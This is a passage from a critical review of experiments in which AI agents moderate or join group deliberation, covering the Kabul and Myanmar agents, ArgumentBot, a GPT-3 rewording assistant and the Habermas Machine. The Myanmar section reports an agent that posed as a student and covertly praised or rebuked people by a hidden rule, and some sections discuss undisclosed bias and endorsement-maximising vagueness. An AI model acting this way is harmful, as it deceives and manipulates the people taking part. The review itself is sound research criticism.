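It is also unclear whether more ideas and fewer objections made the Kabul discussion better, because nobody scored it for respect or for the quality of the reasons. A city that wants usable suggestions may welcome the change, but residents use cons to point out that a plan will not work. An agent with a consensus policy and only supportive messages could discourage cons without ever taking a position. This is a particular concern when a government runs the consultation on its own plans.

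The consultations may have had a more important effect than any change in the mix of posts. Haqbeen, a researcher who helped run the project, writes that the joint experiments led the municipality to let residents elect their *wakils*, or neighbourhood representatives, whom it had previously appointed. This account is the only evidence for the connection, and the decision would be a result of consulting residents, with or without an agent.

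### The Myanmar debate

In the second experiment, the agent took sides. Sixteen graduate students in computer science debated for two days under nicknames such as "seahorse" and "kiwi". On the first day they discussed whether they agreed with recent government taxation as a way to improve education in Myanmar, and on the second whether Myanmar should promote globalisation. The agent's nickname was "dog", and the students found out only at the end that it was a program.

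Eleven students already knew about the issues. The agent posted a supporting message when one of them agreed with the motion and an attacking message when one disagreed. It was neutral toward the other five, who had no prior knowledge. Before and after the debate, the students stated whether they agreed with each motion.

| Group | Agent's behaviour | Changed sides on taxation | Changed sides on globalisation |
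|---|---|---|---|
| 11 students with prior knowledge | Supported or attacked | 1 (9%) | 0 (0%) |
| 5 students without prior knowledge | Neutral | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |

Hadfi and colleagues conclude that the biased agent reinforced people's existing views and polarised the debate. They compare this to an earlier experiment in which Republicans who followed a liberal Twitter bot became more conservative.

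The results do not support that conclusion. The two groups differed both in what they knew and in how the agent treated them, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. People who know little about a subject probably change their minds more easily anyway. Also, no group debated without the agent.

The numbers are also tiny. Three students changed sides on taxation. If those three had been picked at random from the 16, at least two would have come from the group of five about 21% of the time. Only one student changed sides on globalisation, and a student picked at random would have come from the smaller group 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time. Differences like these could easily arise by chance, even if neither knowledge nor the agent had any effect.

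Even a larger experiment of this kind would not show that views had been reinforced, because a student who agrees before and after the debate may have become more certain, less certain or neither. In the Twitter experiment people's views moved further from the other side's, while most of the students in the Myanmar debate kept the same position. The one knowledgeable student who switched went from disagreeing with the tax to agreeing with it, the side the agent favoured.

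The "attacks" were hardly arguments either. The published example, "{name}, could you provide something more constructive?", is a rebuke that would fit under any post. If it had made people hold their views more firmly, the most likely explanation would be irritation. The debate therefore can't show how people respond to real counter-arguments from an agent.

An earlier conference abstract, *A Study on the Polarisation Effects of Biased Conversational Agents* (2020), seems to describe the same debate. It calls the agent's messages "persuasive cues to manipulate debaters" and reports that people without prior knowledge changed their stances. According to the 2021 article, these were the students whom the agent treated neutrally, so their changes of stance don't show that the manipulation worked.

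The agent posed as a fellow student and expressed approval or disapproval according to a hidden rule. This was an attempt to manipulate people, but there is no good evidence that it succeeded.

### Women in Afghan online debates

Women made up only 7% of participants in the Kabul consultation. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* (Hadfi, Okuhara and colleagues, 2023) followed up with a much better designed experiment on women's participation. The researchers chose 240 educated, English-speaking Afghans aged 20 to 30 and randomly assigned them, within each sex, to groups of four with or without the agent. The groups were all women, all men or mixed. Each group spent two hours discussing the fall of Kabul in August 2021 and whether Afghans and other countries would accept the Taliban government as legitimate. Labels such as "Ms. A" and "Mr. B" kept participants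 anonymous but showed their sex.

The agent's messages asked people to elaborate on a point or back up an idea with an argument. It treated everyone alike in single-sex groups, but in mixed groups it responded more positively to women. The researchers did not tell participants about the agent beforehand.

The clearest result comes from the women-only groups, which produced more ideas with the agent than without it (p < 0.0001) and used a more varied vocabulary (p < 0.01). These comparisons are fair because the groups differed only in whether the agent was present. Men in men-only groups also used a more varied vocabulary with the agent.

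Several other comparisons change two things at once. For example, women in women-only groups with the agent raised more issues than women in mixed groups without it, but that difference could come from the agent, the absence of men or both. They also gave more pros and cons than women in mixed groups with the agent. Since both groups had the agent, this suggests that the presence of men held women back and that the agent did not make up for it.

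For ordinary political discussion, the most important comparison is between women in mixed groups with and without the agent. The article reports no significant increase in the issues, ideas, pros or cons these women posted, even though the agent deliberately favoured them, but they did exchange more replies with other participants. The title therefore claims rather more than the experiment found. The agent helped women contribute ideas in women-only groups, but there is little evidence that it helped them debate on equal terms with men.

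The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Each sex took part in four settings (alone or with the other sex, with or without the agent), which gives six pairs of settings to compare. With four types of content and two sexes, there are 48 possible tests, and two or three of them would reach p < 0.05 by chance. The result for women's ideas would remain significant after a strict correction, because 48 × 0.0001 is 0.0048. If the published p-values are uncorrected, the weaker results might not.

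The agent's messages invited people to add ideas and arguments, and a classifier similar to the one that guided the agent then counted them. The higher count may partly reflect people doing as they were asked. That is still useful if the aim is to get quiet people to write something, but it doesn't show that the ideas were good or that anyone took them up. The researchers are modest about what such an agent could do for Afghan women, who need changes in education, law and political representation that no chatbot can provide.

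Favouring women in secret is hard to classify. The agent favoured some speakers without favouring a position on the Taliban. The men had no way of knowing this, whereas a human moderator who calls on women first at least does so openly.

### The same agent with a label

A later trial suggests that the agent can draw out ideas even when people know it is an AI. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2024), in *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan*, put 128 people into groups of two Pashtuns and two Tajiks or Hazaras. Each group wrote one proposal in a two-hour chat and another over three days. In 24 of the 32 groups, chosen at random, the agent took part under the name "AI facilitator", and the researchers explained its role in advance. In the three-day discussion, people in groups with the agent contributed an average of 26.3 ideas,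 compared with 19.8 in the other groups (*d* = 0.43), and wrote about 400 more words.

The trial's main claim, that the agent reduced prejudice, is weaker. The researchers asked how close a relationship people would accept with someone from the other ethnic group, on a scale from 1 (marriage) to 7 (exclusion from the country). The average fell from 3.04 to 2.78 in groups with the agent and rose from 2.50 to 3.00 in groups without it. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but much of it comes from the groups with the agent happening to start with more prejudice. Groups that differ by chance at the start tend to become more similar afterwards. At the end they were only 0.22 points apart, or about 0.15 SDs. Anxiety about the other group followed a similar pattern, and by the end it was nearly the same with the agent (1.17 out of 5) as without it (1.20).

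The trial also had only eight groups without the agent, and the analysis treated each person as independent, although the four people in a conversation affect each other. One very lively or hostile group could therefore have strongly affected the results, including the number of ideas. The researchers did not preregister the trial because they were unsure whether they could carry out research under the Taliban.

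### Agents that optimise a whole discussion

All of these experiments count posts, but people can post a lot while talking past each other. Hadfi and Ito (2022), in *Augmented Democratic Deliberation*, propose measuring the exchange itself. In their view, deliberation requires *feedback loops*, in which one person's contribution influences another's and that influence eventually comes back to the first person. For example, Amina proposes a bus lane, Karim asks what will happen to the street traders, and Amina changes her proposal to make room for them.

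To find the loops, a program would add the author and time of each post to the IBIS labels and look for paths that stay on a topic. It would then score the discussion with a formula:

Δ(G, T) = Σ I(C₁; …; Cₙ | T, Θ)

Here G is the graph of the discussion, T is a model of the topics and Θ is the set of IBIS labels. C₁ to Cₙ are the texts of the posts in one loop, and the sum covers every loop in the graph. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about the other texts from one of them. Hadfi and Ito suggest estimating it with a language model.

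Agents would try to make Δ as large as possible, each working on one branch of the discussion. When an agent found several posts in a row on the same topic, it would add a post below them that continued the topic. This would bring important ideas back to people's attention and connect parts of the discussion that had become separated. People find this work tedious in a thread with thousands of posts, but a program could do it continuously.

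Hadfi and Ito only sketched this proposal and did not test it. Under their formula, two people who keep repeating the same slogans to each other could score highly because their posts predict each other very well, while someone who brings in a new consideration makes the next post harder to predict. Because Δ is a sum, a long quarrel with many loops can also score higher than a short, thoughtful exchange. An agent whose own posts count towards the loops could raise the score just by posting more. The formula includes none of the standards in the Discourse Quality Index, such as respect or giving reasons.

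Hadfi and Ito recognize part of this problem. They warn that loops can lead to endless discussion or echo chambers, and they want to find the conditions under which opinions settle. But opinions can also settle because people follow each other, as they seem to have done in the Geneva experiment on political rights for foreigners. Hadfi and Ito also point out that research on deliberation mostly assumes Western ways of arguing, which an agent could impose on people who reach agreement differently. A sensible first test would be to calculate Δ for transcripts that people have already coded by hand and see whether it ranks them in roughly the same order as the hand coding.

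## ArgumentBot: adding the arguments a group has missed

ArgumentBot posts arguments in a group chat, whereas the agent in Kabul mostly sent encouragement. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi built ArgumentBot at the University of Zurich and tested it on almost 4,400 people in two randomised experiments, which were much larger than the Afghan ones and easier to interpret.

### How the bot picks an argument

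Vuk and colleagues chose the question of whether healthcare should use AI. Two of them independently sorted the answers from their survey of 66 experts into distinct arguments and wrote a short explanation of each. The list has 38 arguments, of which 17 favour AI and 21 are objections or difficulties.

After 2, 5 and 8 minutes of discussion, the program gives an LLM the chat and the list, and tells it to pick at random an argument that nobody has mentioned. The bot then posts that argument as a question, "Have you considered...?", followed by its explanation, but never asks anyone to respond. In one chat, a participant said that AI is biased and another replied that better data would solve this. The bot then asked whether they had considered reliability, arguing that human limitations do not affect AI.

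Unlike an argument graph, the list does not record which arguments attack which, so the bot can detect that nobody has mentioned reliability but not whether reliability answers the objection under discussion.

### The two experiments

The participants, recruited from a UK online panel, discussed the question for ten minutes in groups of four or five. Study 1 took place in July 2024 with 1,786 people and Study 2 in December 2024 with 2,611. The researchers randomly assigned whole groups to have the discussion with or without the bot. In Study 1, the bot appeared as "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)", and Study 2 added "Alex (AI Participant)" and "Alex (AI Moderator)". The researchers then removed the bot's messages and used GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, to identify which arguments on the list each person had mentioned.

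The table compares each version of the bot with the control group in the same study. The last four columns are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

| Name in the chat | Distinct arguments per group | Arguments per person | New arguments noticed | Felt represented | Opportunity to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1:** no bot | 14.7 | | | | |
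| Alex | 16.2 | +0.16* | +0.18* | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | +0.33* | +0.24* | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| **Study 2:** no bot | 15.4 | | | | |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.01 | +0.29* | −0.07 | −0.14* |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | +0.23* | +0.16* | −0.19* | −0.20* |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | +0.06 | +0.19* | −0.15* | −0.12* |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | +0.15* | +0.17* | −0.19* | −0.16* |

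As a moderator, the bot increased the number of distinct arguments groups raised by about 10% in Study 1 and 13% in Study 2, or 8% when its name included "AI". As an ordinary participant, it increased the number of arguments per person in Study 1 but not in Study 2.

The results for the moderator are fairly solid. Vuk and colleagues repeated the analysis with a model that accounts for people in the same chat influencing each other, and the estimates hardly changed.

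It is less clear why the moderator did better than the participant. People may listen more to someone with authority, or they may have noticed the moderators' messages more because only those appeared in orange. Study 2 is evidence against the second explanation. People there reported the most new arguments when the bot was plain "Alex", so they apparently saw its messages but didn't adopt its arguments.

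### What the count captures

The bot posted three arguments in each chat, and groups with the bot raised between 0.8 and 2.0 more arguments than groups without it. Replies to some of the bot's messages could therefore account for the whole increase. Vuk and colleagues count such replies deliberately, because they want to know which arguments people engage with, including those they didn't think of themselves. But if people only agreed with the bot and paraphrased its arguments, that would be a much weaker result than if the group had started to think more widely.

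Some evidence suggests that replies made up much of the increase. In Study 1, the moderator's effect on individuals was twice that of plain "Alex", yet both kinds of group averaged 16.2 distinct arguments. The moderator's effect of 0.33 SDs is roughly 0.8 more arguments per person, or about four more mentions in a group of five. The group gained only 1.5 distinct arguments, so more than half of the extra mentions must have been of arguments that someone else in the group also made. This is consistent with several people answering the same question from the moderator.

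Vuk and colleagues think the bot may also have prompted new ideas. In their example from Study 2, the bot suggested that AI is good at spotting rare symptoms. One participant agreed and added that it could replace a nurse in detecting problems, which led another to ask about mass unemployment among nurses. The bot had not mentioned jobs. But the researchers picked this one chat as an illustration, and job losses probably come up in many discussions of AI without any prompting. In their other example, plain "Alex" mentioned the difficulty of fitting AI into existing healthcare systems, and the participants kept talking about efficiency and jobs.

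The researchers could settle much of this with the existing transcripts. They could run the bot on the control groups' chats, record which arguments it would have posted, and then leave out the bot's arguments, real or hypothetical, from every group's count. If groups with the bot still raised more of the remaining arguments, the bot would have made them think more widely.

The argument counts are also open to doubt. GPT-4o's labels matched those of two of the researchers in 80% of a sample of 100 comments. People who reply to the bot are likely to borrow its wording, which comes straight from the list and is easy for the model to recognise, so the model may miss fewer arguments in discussions with the bot than in those without it. Some entries on the list also overlap, such as "diagnosis speed" and "timeliness of diagnosis", so a single remark about getting results sooner could count twice.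 An original point that none of the experts made would not count at all.

Even when people share more information, they may not use it. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Each person saw only some of the 30 facts, which were split up so that the second-best city looked best to everyone. In some groups, an LLM that knew none of the facts encouraged people to share theirs. These groups mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator (*d* = 0.61), but only 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without one. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of better decisions. The groups' choices depended more on what people said about the city that had looked best at the start than on what they said about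 the other two.

The question discussed in ArgumentBot's chats had no correct answer, so researchers can't run the same check on the bot. They could still test whether people changed their reasons, or whether people could explain the other side's view a week later.

It would also be useful to test ArgumentBot against a list of arguments at the top of the page, since the control groups got nothing. *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (2022) made this kind of comparison using arguments in favour of genetically modified food. People's attitudes became much more positive, but the chatbot was no more persuasive than a plain list. That experiment measured persuasion rather than breadth, and a fixed list can't leave out arguments the group has already made. Still, a list is so much simpler that ArgumentBot should have to work better than one to justify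 its use.

### Why people felt less represented

Vuk and colleagues expected the bot to make participation more balanced and the discussion more representative, but they found neither effect. Their measure of balance may have been unable to detect a change. In Study 2, people in groups with the bot thought that participants had less opportunity to contribute. They also felt less represented, except when the bot was plain "Alex". These effects are small (0.12 to 0.20 SDs), and only the one on representation has any support from Study 1, where it fell just short of significance for the moderator.

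The researchers suggest several reasons:

- Many participants commented that ten minutes was too short.
- The bot's arguments did not always fit what people were discussing, so they may have come across as intrusions.
- A visible moderator may have drawn people into answering it when they would otherwise have made their own points.
- The list contained expert and mainstream arguments, so people with fringe opinions may have felt left out.

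The time limit can't be the whole explanation, because the control groups had ten minutes too. But it could make the other problems worse, since three messages that change the subject interrupt a short chat more than a long one. The second and third reasons seem the most likely, and having the bot pick the missing argument that best fits the conversation might address both. The researchers suggest making the bot more responsive to earlier comments.

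The "representativeness" score is also hard to interpret because it averages the answers to three questions: whether people felt their own views were represented, whether they could speak freely, and whether the discussion included the perspectives of marginalised groups. Lower ratings on the third question could reduce the average even if nobody felt silenced. Separate results for each question would make the score easier to interpret.

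If the aim is balance, asking quiet people to speak probably works better than adding arguments. The facilitator that Alsobay and colleagues tested addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, often to point out that the group hadn't heard from them. In 61% of groups with the facilitator, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of groups without one. Participants felt no less able to contribute, though some disliked being singled out.

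People's impressions can also be too favourable. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues had groups discuss how to divide money among charities. Participants who preferred an LLM facilitator mainly said that it made the discussion more inclusive, but participation was no more equal by any of the researchers' measures. ArgumentBot's participants may instead have been too harsh, so their ratings justify looking for a problem but don't prove that there is one.

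### Does it matter if people know it is an AI?

Disclosure laws such as the EU's AI Act make this a practical question, since a bot that works only when people think it is human could not be used honestly.

Vuk and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions with and without "AI" in the name. The labelled moderator increased the number of arguments per person by 0.08 SDs less than the unlabelled one (95% CI about −0.20 to +0.04), so the label might have made no difference, or it might have removed most of the moderator's 0.23 SD advantage over no bot. The better evidence for disclosure is that the labelled moderator still did better than the control group (p = 0.013). The labelled participant did not, but neither did the unlabelled participant, "Alex", in the same study.

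The researchers offer two explanations. People may care less than we assume about who makes an argument, or they may be so used to AI that they treat it as a normal part of being online. Participants may also have guessed without the label that "Alex" was a program. It posted three messages at fixed times, all with the same opening words, and people discussing AI may have been especially quick to suspect a program. An AI that praises AI also has an apparent interest in the matter, so a label could have a different effect in a discussion about taxes.

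*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, had a less encouraging result. Respondents read about tasks in an organised discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, that either an AI or humans would do. They were less willing to take part when an AI did the task (by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 SDs) and expected the discussion to be worse. They particularly disliked AI handling arguments, which is ArgumentBot's job, but did not mind it checking facts.

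Vuk and colleagues point out that these scenarios were hypothetical, while their own participants dealt with a real bot. The two experiments also measure different things. ArgumentBot's participants had already signed up for a paid study, so the experiment could not detect people who would have stayed away. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the penalty was concentrated among people who see large risks or few benefits in AI. Both results could be right, because telling people about a bot may make little difference to those who take part but still put off sceptics, which would be a serious drawback in a tool for widening the range of views.

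### Who decides what is missing

An argument counts as "missing" only if it is on the bot's list, so whoever writes the list has a good deal of influence over the discussion. Because the bot chooses at random from the arguments not yet mentioned, it tends to correct one-sidedness. If a group has mentioned ten of the 17 arguments for AI and three of the 21 against, 18 of the remaining 25 are against, so the next message has a 72% chance of being an objection.

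But the odds of hearing about a concern also depend on how the researchers divided up the arguments. The list has three arguments about patient data (privacy, misuse and pressure to share data) and one about job losses, so a group that has mentioned none of these is three times as likely to hear about patient data as about job losses. On a more contested question, campaigners would have an incentive to split their best argument into several so that the bot would raise it more often.

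The bot also states each argument without evidence. Its 38 arguments include the claims that AI minimises human biases and that AI reproduces biases in its data. Since the bot posts only three arguments, a group could easily see one of these claims without the other.

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) instead used an LLM to create characters representing people missing from a discussion. As 19 students discussed how to make a campus more sustainable, the tool wrote objections that characters such as a local business owner might raise. Some groups then asked an expert panel how the university's policies would affect small businesses, so the tool influenced what they produced. But one student warned that it could become a "poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". That worry seems right, because an organiser who can quickly simulate a business owner's objections has less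 reason to invite a real one. LLMs are also worse at predicting the opinions of minorities, who are the people most likely to be absent.

In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues grouped more than 12,000 survey respondents in the Netherlands by background and opinion. They had an LLM write a profile of each group, then built a bot that argues from the profile of whichever group is missing from the chat. Because the bot's arguments are based on what members of the public said, they have a better claim to represent absent people than arguments from experts or a model's guesses. But the method needs a large, recent survey on the same question, which few organisers will have.

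### Would it work on a heated topic?

Vuk and colleagues chose AI in healthcare as their topic partly because people were still open to unfamiliar arguments, and they acknowledge that the bot might do worse where views are entrenched. Someone who has argued about abortion for years has probably heard the other side's main points. A group may leave those points out because nobody in it accepts them, and a bot that raises them could look like an opponent. But like-minded groups also leave out more arguments, so the bot would have more to add.

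There is very little direct evidence. Xia and colleagues tested ArgumentBot on two divisive Dutch policies, compulsory energy improvements to homes and more offshore wind farms, and compared it with a bot that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Most groups using ArgumentBot moved towards the middle, while two of the four groups using the other bot moved further in the direction they already leaned. Looking for common ground among people who mostly agree could plausibly have this effect. But only 16 students took part and there was no control group without a bot, so the results justify little more than a larger experiment.

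*Beyond argumentation* reports on one-to-one dialogues in which an AI questioned people about abortion, handguns or voter identification. People with extreme positions became more moderate. The change was largest on abortion, the topic on which supporters of the two US parties initially agreed most, so a topic's reputation may be a poor guide to how open people are. The transcripts suggest that people moderated because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. This is mildly encouraging for ArgumentBot, which offers other considerations without trying to improve anyone's reasoning.

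ArgumentBot could be tried on the more divisive questions used in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026). In that study, groups of three spent up to ten minutes with an LLM facilitator discussing either police use of live facial recognition or work requirements for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some of the groups testing ArgumentBot should lean heavily to one side, because a mixed group will usually raise both sides' main arguments without a bot.

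## The rewording assistant and the Habermas Machine: help without taking a side

Unlike ArgumentBot, which puts new arguments into a discussion, two other well-known systems add none of their own. One helps people phrase their messages to an opponent, and the other writes a statement that a whole group might accept. They show how much an LLM can change a political discussion without arguing for anything. Both ran on models that are now several generations old.

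### Rewording messages about gun control

For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not. They randomly assigned each pair to chat with or without an assistant based on GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI. Only one person in each assisted pair received its suggestions.

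On every other turn, the assistant intercepted that person's first message of more than four words and offered three new versions in random order:

- *Restatement* repeats the partner's main point to show that the writer has understood it.
- *Validation* accepts that other people can legitimately disagree, for example with "I can see you care a lot about this issue".
- *Politeness* makes the same message more courteous.

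The writer could send one of the suggestions, edit it or keep the original, and the partner saw only what the writer sent. Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

Afterwards, everyone rated how far they had felt understood and respected, which Argyle and colleagues call conversation quality. Other questions measured *democratic reciprocity*, a willingness to listen to political opponents in general and respect their views. Where the assistant had made at least one suggestion, the partners of the people using it rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats of the same length, and scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity. The people who used the assistant did not rate the conversation significantly better, but their reciprocity rose by about as much as their partners' did.

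Partners' reciprocity was about 6 points higher in chats that lasted long enough for four suggestions. This might mean that more rewording works better, but only 44% of participants were in chats that long, and people who keep talking to an opponent may already be more receptive. The comparison is also fair only if the assistant did not affect who kept chatting, although Argyle and colleagues ran several checks that support this assumption. They found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

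The users became more open to their opponents, which is a little surprising because nobody was rewording the messages they received. Reading courteous versions of their own messages may have taught them something, or having to pause may have helped. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the unassisted pairs got no suggestions. A control group whose assistant only corrected grammar would have helped distinguish them.

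As Argyle and colleagues had predicted, the assistant did not change people's views on gun policy more than an ordinary chat did. They find this reassuring because it suggests that an LLM can improve a conversation without steering people towards a position. *Beyond argumentation* did include a grammar-correction control. In its first experiment, an AI that asked people for arguments supporting their view moderated extreme positions on a gun regulation related to mental health, compared with AI help in regulating emotions or correcting grammar. So asking people for reasons may change their opinions when working on their tone does not, even if the AI never argues for a side.

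### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The Habermas Machine works with a whole group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, whose theory also lies behind the Discourse Quality Index. They built it at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and tested it on people in the UK, usually in groups of five. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question:

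1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several proposals.
5. The participants rank the proposals themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
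6. Each person privately criticises this statement. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants vote again.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The participants know that an algorithm writes the statements, and they never talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues compare the machine to a mediator who meets each party privately before proposing a deal.

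The model in step 3 learned from rankings by earlier participants. For each person, it gives every draft a score, *r*, which determines how likely that person is to prefer draft *a* to draft *b*:

P(*a* over *b*) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If *a* scores one point more than *b*, the probability is about 73%.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If none does, for example because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its weakest victory. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when an LLM writes all the drafts.

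Suppose draft A supports lowering the voting age, B opposes it, and C proposes a trial in local elections. Of five people, two rank the drafts A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, although it would come last if only first choices counted. The method therefore tends to favour statements that most people can accept, though some may still dislike the winner.

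Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the machine to how strongly people endorsed its statements.

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training and were promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants then saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and endorsed its statements more strongly. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but the difference in endorsement remained when the researchers controlled for length.

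The machine's advantage over amateur mediators is modest. Professional mediators might have done better, and neither the machine nor the human mediators could use critiques, which a skilled human would probably use well. Speed and cost are a better argument for the machine, which writes a statement in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes.

A separate set of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less like the writer's personal opinion. But the ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement fairly summarized the group's opinions or included the minority's view, the two questions that seem most important for a political mediator.

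The critiques made a difference. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but only one version of the machine used them. Participants ranked that version's statements higher.

### Did groups become less divided?

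Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of each group from the majority's. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 points, a four-to-one split scores 60, and unanimity scores 100. Across three sets of groups, the score rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching sides in every fifth group. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score reflects only which side people are on, so a move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts as much as a complete change of mind.

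In another 75 groups, participants rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and division did not change. Tessler and colleagues describe this as a direct exchange of views, but participants could only read each other's paragraphs, not reply to them. The comparison shows that the machine had more effect on division than exposure to other opinions did, but not that it works better than a conversation.

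The machine may not have been essential either. In an exploratory analysis, views converged about as much when the human mediator's statement had won. That suggests much of the convergence came from the procedure of writing privately and then judging a joint statement, whoever drafted it.

The researchers also checked whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions. They converted each text into a list of numbers and placed it on a line from "disagree" to "agree", which let them estimate how much each side's opinions had influenced the statement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave them somewhat more influence than their share of the group. Despite this influence on the wording, the majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29% to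 32% of discussions that began with a disagreement compared with 20% to 26%.

Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population took part in an online citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions in 2023. Division within groups fell again. On some questions, separate groups also moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not move. Groups whose statements leaned further towards one side were not significantly more likely to move that way, which is some evidence against bias in the machine, but this analysis was exploratory. Every group also used the machine, so the assembly can't show how far people would have moved without it.

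### Use since 2024

According to Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the Habermas Machine was still an experimental system in 2025, and only its designers had tested it. The 2026 essay by Tessler and colleagues lists questions that only real use could answer, such as whether people would take part in good faith when a decision depended on the result. The machine relies on people writing what they think, so someone who learned how it weighs opinions could overstate theirs to pull the statement in their direction.

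Other researchers have used parts of the idea. Tessler and colleagues mention a similar tool that improved the notes users of the social network X write to correct misleading posts. *Beyond Moderation* tested a system that writes consensus statements between rounds of an online discussion, lets participants vote on them and suggests what to discuss next. Participants preferred these conversations and their outcomes, and the effects were strongest among people who began with extreme views. This is encouraging because the participants also talked to each other, but it isn't a replication. *Habermolt* (2026) instead hands the deliberation to AI representatives.

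The designers also want to involve far more people. In their example, 1,000 residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to find than if a model merged 1,000 opinions at once. The designers have not tested this scheme, and they warn that seeking endorsement from everyone in a large group could produce short, bland statements.

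Minority views are also at greater risk in large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that LLMs summarising large deliberations tended to under-represent minority positions. The Habermas Machine did better in groups of five, but it was specially trained and used a voting procedure, and each dissenter was a fifth of the group. An organiser who asks an ordinary chatbot to summarise a consultation can't count on the same result.

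### Does help with agreement hide disagreement?

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that when reasonable people hold conflicting values, their deliberation should make the conflict visible. The rewording assistant could make it less visible by softening what people say, and the Habermas Machine could do the same by finding a statement that everyone can endorse.

There is some evidence that the assistant softened messages. The versions people sent contained more hedges and expressions of agreement than their originals, although every pair disagreed about gun laws. Argyle and colleagues reply that rewording left the topics of the messages unchanged. But rewording can weaken a claim without changing its topic. For example, "Background checks are useless" and "I see why you want background checks, but I have doubts" are both about background checks. A partner may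 also feel understood because of a sentence that GPT-3 wrote and the sender barely read.

The better reply is that the sender stayed in control, and that Argyle and colleagues wanted people to respect each other while continuing to disagree. Opinions on gun policy did not change. Asking people after the chat what their partner thinks about gun laws would be an easy way to check whether the disagreement also stayed visible. If those in assisted chats guessed worse, the rewording would have made the conversation more courteous but left people understanding each other less well.

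The objection is more serious for the Habermas Machine, because Tessler and colleagues trained it to maximise endorsement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that high rankings can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the machine just found acceptable wording. Participants' answers suggest that wording played a part. In 60.3% of discussions they reported that their view had not changed, and in 66.6% they said the group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. These figures total more than 100%, so people must have given both answers in at least a quarter of discussions. The machine may have expressed their view better than they had, or the statement may have been vague enough to suit them. *The Deliberative Deficit* suggests using a measure like the Deliberative Reason Index to tell reasoned agreement from acceptable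 wording.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground doesn't have to mean agreement on the issue. A statement can report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people can endorse it as an accurate account of their views. This seems right, and a statement like this would be very useful to a council about to vote. However, no rule requires the machine to report disagreement, so it will do so only when the resulting statement is likely to win. Organisers could add such a rule, for example by asking for a list of unresolved points alongside each statement.

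Palomo Hernández goes further and argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. He says Habermas asks people to be open to agreement when they argue but does not expect them to reach it, and treats every outcome as open to challenge. The machine, by contrast, fails unless it produces agreement. That criticism is somewhat unfair, because the machine can also describe disagreement. His other main objection, that participants never give each other reasons or respond to any, is harder to answer. As a result, there is hardly any discussion to score on the Discourse Quality Index. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy that people build face to face, but argue that people may be more honest when nobody else can judge them.

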